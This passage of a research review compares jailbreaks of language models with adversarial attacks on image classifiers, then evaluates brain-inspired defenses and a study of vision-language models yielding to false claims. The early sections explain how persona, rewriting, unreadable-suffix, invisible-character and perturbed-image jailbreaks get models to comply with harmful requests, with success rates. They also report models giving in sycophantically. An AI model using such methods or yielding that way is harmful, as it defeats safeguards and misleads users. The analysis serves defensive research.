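The results for the persona attack match those of the role-play study. Rewriting and code kept the model from detecting the harm while it processed the prompt, so these are failures of perception, at least at first. The harm signal returned once the model began to answer, strongly after rewriting and more weakly after code, but Chua and colleagues argue that the model had already committed to an answer by then.

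The rewriting result is odd because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Evidently, a signal measured at one layer doesn't determine what the model will do. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that jailbreaks weakened the harm signal most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, one persona attack weakened it relatively little and still succeeded about 97% of the time. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested four small models and found the harm signal as strong on requests they answered under attack as on those they refused. However, that attack took effect only after the model had read the request, so it couldn't have weakened the signal.

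Chua and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, both while reading and while answering. The average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fell to less than a quarter of what it had been. This supports the idea that a weak link between the two signals leaves a model vulnerable. But the training also included direct examples of refusal, which may explain part of the drop.

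### Attacks on circuitry and attacks on training

If some jailbreaks are failures of perception and others are failures of decision, "adversarial example" and "jailbreak" may be poor names for the underlying problems. Pfau suggests a different division in *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*. A "cognition attack" exploits one model's particular circuitry by making useful parts of it combine in a harmful way. A "generalization attack" exploits a gap in training, where the examples did not determine how the model should behave.

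Pfau's example of a gap is a user who says that someone will kill them unless the model explains how to build a weapon. Training on ordinary questions probably won't determine what the model should do in this case. Pfau argues that more ordinary training data should steadily reduce such gaps but may not help against attacks on circuitry. Rewording or filtering the input should stop many attacks on circuitry, but not a story whose meaning survives the rewording.

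Researchers can test which kind an attack is with the method Crawford and colleagues used on images, which is to retrain the same model from a different random start and check whether the attack still works. If it does, the cause is probably in the data or the training; otherwise, it is in one copy's circuitry. By this test, image perturbations fall on both sides of Pfau's line, because some exploit features that every copy learns and others exploit a single copy's bugs. Persuasion looks like a gap in training, because all seven of Cialdini's principles raised compliance in models from three different companies.

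Encoded requests are harder to classify. Pfau lists Base64 among the attacks on circuitry, while Wei and colleagues used it as their main example of a gap in safety training. The safety-training explanation fits better, because the model's circuitry worked well enough to decode the question and answer it sensibly. Many-shot prompting fits neither category well. It uses a general ability rather than a quirk of one model, but more safety training raised the number of examples needed without changing how quickly they took effect.

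Pfau's division is useful mainly because it predicts which remedies will work. It doesn't replace a threat model, since it describes why an attack succeeds but not what the attacker wants or what limits apply.

### Unreadable suffixes, invisible characters and perturbed images

Some attacks combine the methods of one threat model with the aims of the other. The best known adds an unreadable suffix to a harmful request. An automated search, sometimes guided by gradients, finds the suffix, which gives neither a person nor a model any reason to comply. Chowdhury and colleagues summarize the 2024 work on refusal as showing that such suffixes suppress the refusal direction inside the model and redirect the attention heads that contribute to it.

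Some suffixes also seem closely tuned to their circumstances. Anthropic found that one greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when used alone but had a much smaller effect in a prompt full of examples, as we would expect from an attack on circuitry. But *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) mentions suffixes that work on several models, so at least some probably exploit something the models share.

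The threat model is still that of a jailbreak, because the attacker wants forbidden output, can send any text, and doesn't need to hide the gibberish from anyone. But the attack isn't a semantic jailbreak, so a perplexity limit can at least detect the cruder strings.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, made the added text invisible by using characters that a screen doesn't display but that a language model still processes as tokens. They tested 50 harmful questions on four open models.

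| Model | Plain question | Random invisible characters | Chosen invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The figures are attack success rates as judged by GPT-4. As with noise in images, random invisible characters did far less than chosen ones.

This attack is the closest text equivalent to the image threat model. The original input is a plain question, and a person who looks at the altered version sees exactly the same words, so the correct response hasn't changed. But the invisible change is large, because the hidden text amounts to thousands of tokens. An ε for text based on what people can see would place no limit on what the model receives.

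Invisibility also gives this attacker little advantage, because the visible question is openly harmful and anyone who checked it would refuse. Hidden characters help only when the attack has to get past a human reader, for example when someone pastes an innocent-looking passage into a chatbot without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. Gao and colleagues report that their method also works for attacks of that kind.

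With vision-language models, an attacker can perturb an image instead of the text. Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda with a budget of 16/255 and gave it to a model together with harmful written requests. This one picture made the model comply with many kinds of request, including kinds they hadn't used to make it. The attack worked on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and a picture made for one could also work on another.

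"Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models" attributes the weakness to the number of choices an image gives the attacker. In MiniGPT-4, a 224-by-224 picture takes up the same input space as 32 text tokens. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>128</sup> possible texts of that length, compared with about 10<sup>362,507</sup> possible pictures. Pixel values are also nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. The comparable search for text took about 12 times as much computation. Image classifiers have the same vulnerability, and a defense that works on images could in principle help here.

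But the attack takes only its tools from the image threat model. Its goal and measure of success are those of a jailbreak. The limit on pixel changes is also optional, and Qi and colleagues ran a version without one, which started from random noise and could use any pixel values. That would not be a valid attack on an image classifier, because the correct label depends on what the picture shows. Here the model should refuse the written request whatever the picture shows, so a defense that held against every perturbation within 16/255 would still leave the attacker free to send a different picture.

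## Brain-inspired defenses tested on images

Researchers built the brain-inspired vision defenses for a weaker attacker, who must keep pixel changes within a set limit and only wants a wrong label. Different defenses copy the wiring of the visual system, eye movements, recorded brain activity, or the way sight develops in childhood. Nearly all of them beat an undefended network in their creators' own tests. Whether that makes them good defenses depends on how strong the attack was, what the creators compared the defense with, and whether anyone tested it with an attack designed to break it.

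### Copying the machinery of vision

VOneNet imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, noticed that networks with a layer closely matching primate V1 were also harder to attack, so they put a simulated V1 in front of ordinary image classifiers. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, as V1 neurons do. Some units imitate simple cells, which respond only when a stripe falls in the right place, and others imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The simulated V1 also adds random variation, because real neurons don't always respond identically to the same signal. Training adjusts the classifier but not the simulated V1.

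Predictive feedback imitates the visual cortex's many backward connections. Later layers of the network, which represent whole objects, predict the activity of earlier layers, and the network adjusts its activity over several passes to reduce the mismatch. A faint pattern that fits no object should then fade. One reason to try this is that Elsayed and colleagues suggested feedback might explain why their perturbations worked mainly on hurried viewers. But Gaziv and colleagues later found that longer viewing didn't protect people from their stronger perturbations, which is a reason for doubt.

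*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defense inspired by eye movements. Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps, and they see less detail and color away from the center of the visual field, so the brain never classifies a single frozen frame. The defense imitates this by turning each picture into four copies, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy and slightly changes its position, contrast and color. It then enlarges the copies to the original size and has the network classify them together.

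The rest of this defense draws on auctions rather than biology. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still mostly represent a dog. They therefore combine predictions from many layers. Averaging them would let an attacker succeed by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong label. Their method for combining them, called CrossMax, first rescales the scores so that no single layer or label can dominate, then uses one of the higher scores for each label instead of the highest. The released code uses the third highest.

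### Copying brain recordings

Neural-data regularization makes fewer assumptions about which part of the brain's machinery matters. For any two images, an experimenter can measure how similar the brain's responses are, and how similar the network's are. Call these similarities *S*<sup>brain</sup> and *S*<sup>net</sup>. In simplified form, training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\big(S^{\text{net}}_{ij}-S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

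The first term is the usual loss for wrong labels. The second penalizes the network when its responses to images *i* and *j* are more or less similar than the brain's responses to them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Li and colleagues used recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1. Other researchers have used recordings from 188 neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of vision that represents objects.

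Recording directly from neurons usually requires surgery, so *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used scans of brain activity in people looking at photographs. Because the volunteers had seen far fewer images than a network needs for training, the researchers trained a separate model to predict each brain area's response to any picture and used its predictions as the targets.

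### Copying childhood

Newborns see blurred images with little color and can't detect faint contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements into a schedule of visual development from birth to age 25. They trained a network on images that first looked as they would to a newborn, then gradually became sharper, more colorful and richer in faint detail. In the main version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life.

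The aim was to make the network rely on shape. An ordinary network tends to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people say "cat". The ordinary network classified such pictures by shape about a third of the time, and the developmentally trained one did so about 70% to 94% of the time, depending on the settings. Most of the improvement came from the gradual change in contrast, not from blur, which earlier work had emphasized. A network that received the same stages in random order relied less on shape. That comparison didn't test attacks, so it doesn't show whether the order also makes a network robust.

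### How large the gains are

The table gives a typical result for each defense with published figures. The first three results come from a summary by Mineault and colleagues. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used.

| Defense | Test and budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end (VOneNet) | PGD at "high strength" | Same network without it | 37.1 points more accurate |
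| Mouse V1 recordings | Random noise, σ = 0.08 | Same network without them | 22.5 points more accurate |
| Macaque IT recordings | PGD, ℓ∞ of 0.001 | Same network without them | 20.9 points more accurate |
| Human brain scans | PGD, a range of ℓ∞ budgets | Undefended network; random and shuffled targets | More accurate, most of all with a late visual area |
| Multi-scale ensemble | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Best adversarially trained networks | About 72% correct on CIFAR-10, similar to the top three |
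| Developmental training | PGD, ℓ∞ of 0.001 | Same network trained on sharp images | 39% correct, up from 11% |

These gains can't be ranked against each other. The mouse result is for random noise rather than an attack, and random noise does far less damage than a chosen perturbation of the same size. The VOneNet gain depends heavily on the network behind the front end. It was about the same for a second network, CORnet-S, but only 18.1 points for AlexNet, which is older and simpler.

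The budgets differ even more. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, or 31 times the 0.001 in the macaque and developmental rows. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, so saving the attacked picture as such a file would remove the perturbation through rounding. An undefended network that gets only 11% right under an attack this small is very fragile, and 39% is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of how well the defense would work against attacks at 8/255.

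Lu and colleagues also compared their developmental network with adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, as expected, but the developmental network was about twice as accurate under one kind of random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. These results make developmental training attractive for cameras in bad weather or poor light, but they are a weaker argument for using it against an attacker, who will use gradients rather than random noise.

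### Which parts of the human brain help

In a 2024 study, Shao and colleagues tested whether brain recordings help only because they add an extra term to the training, in which case almost any numbers would work. They trained seven copies of ResNet-18, each guided by one area of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that recognizes objects. In this study, the stream runs from V1 to an area called TO. Of the four control networks, one had no guidance, one was guided by a predictor with random weights, and two were guided by real V1 or TO responses to a different picture.

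The four controls were about equally easy to attack. All seven guided networks did better, and guidance from later areas helped more. Gains were smallest with V1 and V2, larger with V4, larger still with three areas further along, and largest with TO. The pattern held under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and also on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, though the gains there were smaller. When the researchers froze the networks and trained a new component to write captions from their internal activity, the captions' resistance to attack followed the same order.

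The shuffled controls are the best evidence in this field that the content of the recordings matters. They used real brain responses with all their usual statistics and removed only the match between response and picture, and the benefit disappeared.

It was still unclear what the networks had learned from the brain. One popular explanation was that they now relied on coarser features. Any picture is a mixture of broad areas of light and dark (low spatial frequencies) and fine detail (high spatial frequencies). Ordinary networks depend a lot on fine detail, where a faint perturbation is hard to notice. A rival explanation involved a narrow band of middle frequencies, from 28 to 56 cycles across the image. People struggle to recognize objects when noise covers this "human channel", but cope well with noise at other frequencies.

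Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both explanations on the same guided networks. They attacked each network and measured which frequencies the successful perturbations used, since an attack limited in size should concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Networks that relied more on the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between robustness and reliance on the lowest frequencies was 0.87.

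Neither explanation held up in a direct test, despite the very high correlations. The researchers trained new networks on sets in which 30% or 50% of the pictures had usable structure only in a chosen frequency band. In those pictures, they scrambled the positions of the patterns at all other frequencies. The networks came to rely on the chosen band. Those that relied on the human channel became easier to attack, more so when the bias was stronger. Those that relied on low frequencies improved slightly at best, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the guided networks. Combining the two bands also made networks less robust than ordinary training did.

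The preference for certain frequencies is therefore more likely a side effect of brain guidance than the reason it works. Shao and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from how the network arranges its categories. If all its responses to dogs lie close together and far from its responses to cats, a small change to a picture of a dog is less likely to make the network classify it as a cat. They cite earlier work in which networks that copied only the rough layout of the brain's responses also became more robust. This is plausible, but researchers have yet to test features of the layout one at a time, as they did with the frequency bands.

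### What a perfect recording could add

Brain recordings are scarce and noisy, so a small gain might mean only that the data were poor. Mineault and colleagues avoided this problem with a simulation that replaced the brain with an artificial network. They trained this "teacher" adversarially on MNIST-1D, a set of short artificial signals that are quick to generate and learn, and then trained "student" networks in several ways. The results below show the students' accuracy under attack in the hardest reported case, with the smallest training set and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16.

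| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From labels alone | 45% |
| From labels and the teacher's internal similarities | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

The students that matched the teacher were trained without attacked examples, yet they closed 17 points of the 23-point gap between ordinary and adversarial training. Matching the teacher's similarities evidently transferred some of its robustness. Adversarial training was still better, and combining the two methods improved on it by at most one point.

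The simulation also favored the brain-inspired method, because the teacher was robust to the same kind of attack used in the test and the students received its activity without measurement error. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished. They suggest training a model to predict the brain's responses and using its cleaner predictions in place of the raw recordings, much as Shao and colleagues did with their brain scans.

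The brain may also be a less robust teacher than the simulated one. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, describe a neuron in macaque IT that responded most strongly to pictures of pressure gauges, but after a minor perturbation responded most strongly to pictures of dogs. Guo and colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as these neurons. An animal's judgment could be steadier than any single neuron because it depends on many of them, but a network that copies neurons one by one may also copy their weaknesses.

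Mineault and colleagues' main complaint is that most papers compare a brain-guided network only with an undefended one, a comparison almost any sensible defense will win. Someone choosing a defense needs to know whether brain data beats adversarial training, or at least adds something to it. Mineault and colleagues also point out that these methods use the brain's responses to clean images, and that nobody has a theory of why this should help with attacked ones. They recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, which would show where in the visual system the perturbation loses its effect.

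### Defenses that only hid the gradient

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attacker has computed a useless gradient. Security researchers call the second case gradient masking. Some perturbations within the budget still fool the network, but the attack can't find them.

This happened to one of the earliest brain-inspired defenses. Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units were either almost fully on or almost fully off, and reported unprecedented resistance to repeated gradient attacks on handwritten digits. Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* that those attacks had failed for numerical reasons.

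For example, a common switch-like unit computes *s* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), and its slope is *s*(1 − *s*). At *x* = 20, the true slope is about two billionths, but in the usual 32-bit number format, a computer rounds *s* to exactly 1 and calculates a slope of exactly 0. The attack then can't tell which way to change the input, although a large enough change would still switch the unit off. Brendel and Bethge stabilized the gradient calculation, and their attacks succeeded efficiently. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the networks' robustness was more than this numerical effect.

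Seven years later, the multi-scale ensemble also failed. It had looked more convincing because it did well against AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Perturbations computed against it also looked meaningful to people. Optimizing a blank image toward the label "cat" produced the features of a cat, which usually happens only with robust networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network with this property would also be robust.

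Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two sources of gradient masking. The random noise and shifts changed the gradient from one run to the next, and the CrossMax vote made the gradient a poor guide to nearby errors. They trained the defense with its official code, which gave somewhat lower scores than the original paper reported for larger models. They then added well-known remedies for this masking one by one, all within a budget of 8/255.

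| Attack | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but aimed at a copy that averages the votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found perturbations against that easier copy, and then used them on the real defense. Combining this attack with a second one brought the final scores down to about 11% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so these figures could be off by six or seven points, which is small compared with the 50-point fall.

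Their first report wrongly claimed even more. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, with a possible total of 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

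Fort also defended the method in the reply. In preliminary tests, a stronger version using all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a properly limited adaptive attack. This result is compatible with the corrected 14% because the two sides tested different versions, but it is less than half of the 48% that the original paper reported.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked picture of a house that the network called a road, and one of the sea that it called a mountain. Given a short list of labels, the audience mostly agreed with the network. Bartoldson and colleagues had measured this problem and found that about 28% of their network's failures were on pictures that no longer fit their labels. If the same share of the ensemble's failures on CIFAR-10 were on such pictures, leaving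 them out would raise its score from 11% to only about 15%. Two chosen pictures and the opinion of one audience aren't enough evidence for a larger correction, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their perturbations didn't look like anything in particular.

Zhang and colleagues warn that arguments from human vision "are by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". If the ensemble had held up, it would have joined the three approaches they count as lasting: adversarial training, certificates, and the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues.

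Their result also affects how much to trust the other defenses. Like the ensemble, VOneNet adds randomness when it classifies a picture, so it needs the same kind of adaptive test. Brain guidance and developmental training change only how the network learns, so the trained network is an ordinary one whose gradients an attacker can compute directly. Gradient masking is therefore less likely in those cases, though the switch-like networks show that training alone can cause it.

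### Are more human-like networks harder to fool?

If processing images as people or monkeys do makes networks robust, networks that do so more closely should generally be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 vision models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took each model's scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection that compares networks with brain recordings and human behavior and also measures their performance on difficult images. They then attacked the models using AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

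Similarity to humans was only weakly linked to robustness. The average match with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. The average match with human behavior explained about 7% at the smallest perturbation budget and nothing statistically detectable at larger ones. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those that measured how a model handles texture and whether it prefers shape, so averaging over many kinds of human-likeness can hide the few that matter for attacks.

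Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack couldn't run on them. They blamed altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier studies may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. This is a good reason to doubt the 37-point gain, but it doesn't show that the defense fails.

Making networks robust doesn't reliably make them more like brains, either. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with neural recordings from two macaques. They used each animal's neural activity to calculate how strongly each picture leaned toward one answer in a choice such as "cat or dog", did the same for each network, and correlated the results. Two observers with similar strategies should agree on which pictures are clear and which are doubtful.

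| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training increased agreement among the networks but not between the networks and the monkeys. It seems to lead different networks to a shared solution that differs from the brain's. The exact values are uncertain because the data came from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each, but agreement between the monkeys was about twice as high as agreement between the monkeys and any group of networks.

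The most recent evidence comes from an experiment with people that Reznik and colleagues reported in November 2026. Four robust networks did no better than chance at predicting human answers to pictures designed to make the networks disagree. The majority answer of other viewers predicted each person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. Even when all ten viewers agreed on a picture, each network matched their answer only about half the time. Among 17 further robust networks, those that held up better under attack were no better at predicting people's answers.

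These results are compatible with the brain-guidance experiments. Shao and colleagues changed one network's training and compared it with closely matched controls, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison of 118 models that differ in many ways. But a network can evidently become robust without becoming human-like. An engineer who only wants robustness therefore has no need for brain guidance unless it is easier than other methods or produces more robust networks.

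### What the gains establish

Brain data can make a network harder to attack with small pixel changes, and the shuffled controls show that this depends on how the brain responds to each picture. The result is interesting for the study of vision, but its contribution to security is so far small. The clearest gains are over undefended networks, and the one defense that appeared to match the best defenses at 8/255 lost most of its accuracy under an adaptive attack.

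Brain data could still usefully supplement adversarial training. Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining one more point of robustness from adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computation. If good recordings supplied that point, as the similarities did in their simulation, they might halve the computation needed for a very large training run. A researcher could test this by adding human or macaque data to one of the leading adversarially trained networks and running adaptive attacks on it at the full budget.

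Even a success on images would apply only to pixel attacks. A semantic jailbreak changes what the reader understands, so its story might also persuade a person whose brain is being recorded as they read it.

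## Brain alignment tested against verbal manipulation

Nearly all tests of whether brain-like models are harder to attack have used pixel changes. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether vision-language models that process pictures more like people do are also harder to mislead with false claims about those pictures. They describe their study as the first to connect these two properties. They reasoned that a model whose internal activity stays close to a picture's contents has information that could counter a false claim about it.

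### How the experiment worked

A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers and the user's text and writes the reply. Shah and colleagues measured brain alignment in the encoder alone, using recordings of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

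For each model and person, the researchers fitted a linear formula that used the encoder's output for a photograph to predict the person's brain response to it, then tested the formula on other photographs. The alignment score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over a brain region and over the eight people. They calculated this score for each of 12 open models on six sets of visual brain regions. The models' overall scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.351 to 0.416.

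To test resistance, Shah and colleagues took 128 photographs and had another language model write false claims about them. The claims misidentified an object, gave it a wrong attribute such as color, denied that it was there, miscounted, or backed a falsehood with an appeal to authority. Each of these five categories had ten levels, meant to be increasingly persuasive, for 6,400 trials per model and 76,800 in all. The model being tested had to agree or disagree with each claim. If it disagreed, a second message applied more pressure, and agreeing at either point counted as giving in. They call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user at the expense of the truth.

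The models differed enormously. SmolVLM-500M gave in 3.7% of the time and PaliGemma2-10B 99.5% of the time.

### What the correlations can support

Overall brain alignment did not predict resistance. More brain-like models tended to give in less often (correlation −0.255), but a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 42% of the time (p = 0.424). Shah and colleagues then looked at each brain region separately.

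| Brain regions | Correlation with giving in | p (one-directional shuffling test) |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 to V3, and part of V4) | −0.441 | 0.071 |
| Processing streams, from early to late areas | −0.244 | 0.232 |
| Areas that respond to places | −0.178 | 0.316 |
| Areas that respond to faces | −0.111 | 0.403 |
| Areas that respond to bodies | −0.069 | 0.456 |
| Areas that respond to words | −0.064 | 0.458 |

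They call early visual cortex a reliable predictor mainly because of a bootstrap. This method draws 12 models at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation varies. The 95% interval ran from −0.740 to −0.031, which just excludes zero.

The ordinary test of a correlation gives a different answer. With *n* models and a correlation of *r*, it calculates

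$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{-0.441\times\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{1-0.441^2}}\approx-1.55$$

For 12 models, this corresponds to p ≈ 0.15. If early visual alignment were unrelated to resistance, about one in seven samples of 12 models would show a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The matching 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to +0.18, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a slight effect the other way. Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow with so few data points. The shuffling test in the table gives a similar result to the ordinary test, since its p-value of 0.071 counts only negative correlations and roughly doubles when both directions are included.

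Shah and colleagues also note that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, and put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.001. That figure would make sense if the 12 results were independent, but any two of them share ten models, so they will nearly always have the same sign. The correlations for processing streams and for places passed this test too, but the paper doesn't treat either as a finding.

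The correlation depends heavily on one model, PaliGemma2-10B, which had both the lowest early visual score and the highest rate of giving in. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.325 (p ≈ 0.33). The study used a version that Google fine-tuned to write image captions, so it may be a poor guide to how a conversational model responds to pressure.

The paper's most striking result is a correlation of −0.597 (p = 0.040) between early visual alignment and giving in to claims that a visible object isn't there. It is the only significant result among 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim. At the usual 5% threshold, 30 tests would produce 1.5 significant results on average even if there were no real effects. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The corrected threshold they give, 0.0083, is for six tests, and for 30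 it would be 0.0017.

They argue that the pattern still makes anatomical sense, because early visual cortex should help most against claims about what is visible and less against social pressure. The other categories don't fit this explanation well. The correlation for appeals to authority (−0.413) was about the same as for misidentified objects (−0.409) and stronger than for false counts (−0.286).

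None of this rules out the effect. A study would need about 38 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.44, and Hoak and colleagues used 118 to compare brain alignment with pixel robustness. For now, the early visual result is a reasonable hypothesis, but 12 models are too few to confirm it.

### Did the models change their minds?

The measure of giving in has a more basic problem, which is that every claim in the experiment was false and the paper describes no control with true ones. A model could therefore appear completely gullible by agreeing with everything, or perfectly resistant by disagreeing with everything, without using the picture at all. Five of the 12 models agreed with more than 80% of the false claims at the first message, while SmolVLM-500M agreed with almost none. Some of these models may simply tend to give the same answer whatever the claim.

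The results by difficulty level support the same conclusion. If persuasion explained the successes, the elaborate prompts should have succeeded more often than the simple ones, but the average rate was 69.8% at the lowest level and 62.3% at the highest. A weak suggestion worked 74.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for extreme pressure. Invented statistics had the highest success rate, at 86.5%, so the wording had some effect, but the higher levels did not raise the success rate as intended.

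The second message comes closer to talking a model out of a correct answer, because it was sent only after the model had disagreed with the false claim. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then gave in 0.7% of the time, and its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-2B, gave in 69.0% of the time. Yet the older model had the highest early visual alignment score of the 12 models. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between early visual alignment and giving in after the second message is about −0.45, which is again not significant with 12 models.

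Two entries in the data also need checking. The model labeled LFM-2-VL-8B has 450 million parameters, not eight billion, according to the paper's appendix. At both stages, it gives in at the same rate as a larger model from the same family, to a tenth of a percentage point. If one set of results was entered twice, the study has behavioral results for only 11 models. Leaving the entry out changes the main correlation only slightly, to about −0.48.

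### Why denying a picture is not a jailbreak

Even if the effect were real, it would apply to a different attack. When a user shows a model a photograph of a dog and insists that there is no dog, the photograph settles the question, and the model can process the image again. The correct answer is also fixed in advance, so a tester can count successes without a judge.

A text-only jailbreak usually includes no image, so even perfect vision wouldn't help a model check whether a user really is a nurse. Many jailbreaks don't depend on a false belief. Role-play can be openly fictional, and in the tests on small open models it often weakened refusal without hiding that the request was harmful. A jailbroken model may also say something entirely accurate that it was trained to withhold, unlike a model that gives in about the dog, which says something false.

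The measurement has the same limitation. Shah and colleagues scored the vision encoder, which has no role when a request contains only text. The language model has to weigh the picture against the user's pressure, but they didn't measure how closely its handling of the user's words resembled a person's. They similarly conclude that a good encoder is not enough if the language model is too compliant, citing the two LFM models, which had brain-like encoders but gave in 96.5% of the time.

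The locket example falls between the two cases, because the distorted letters in the picture were evidence against the user's story. Closer attention to the picture might have helped, but not if the user had told the same story without an image.

### Language models trained on brain recordings

A closer test would try to jailbreak a language model trained on brain recordings of people using language. No published study appears to have done this or tested such a model against persuasion or any other verbal manipulation. Researchers have trained models on brain recordings of reading, moral judgment and social perception, but have tested them on other things.

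Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, ran the best-controlled experiment on reading. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They trained versions of three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, to carry less information about the readers' brain activity without getting worse at predicting text. They trained control versions the same way, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the words.

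On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other linguistic skills, the versions pushed away from the brain did worse overall than the controls, though the results for GPT-2 were weak. Versions pushed toward the brain did better than the controls, but in some settings the original models, with no extra training, did best. Merlin and Toneva mention safety as a reason for interest in brain alignment, but they tested only linguistic skills. Better linguistic skill could help a model resist jailbreaks, but it could also make the model more vulnerable, since it has to understand an obfuscated request before it can answer it.

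In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained several BERT-type models on fMRI recordings, on a benchmark of everyday moral questions, or on both. The recordings came from people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong the actions were. Training on the brain data didn't reliably improve the models' answers. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with the recordings and 79.0% without them, while DeBERTa averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Scores varied widely between runs.

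The training didn't make the models noticeably more brain-like either. BERT-large's alignment score went from 0.217 to 0.213 and DeBERTa's from 0.271 to 0.273. A forum post about the project, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, calls the attempt inconclusive, and Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little brain data. Even a clear success would not have shown whether the training protects against jailbreaks, because a model can judge correctly that an action is wrong and still help with it.

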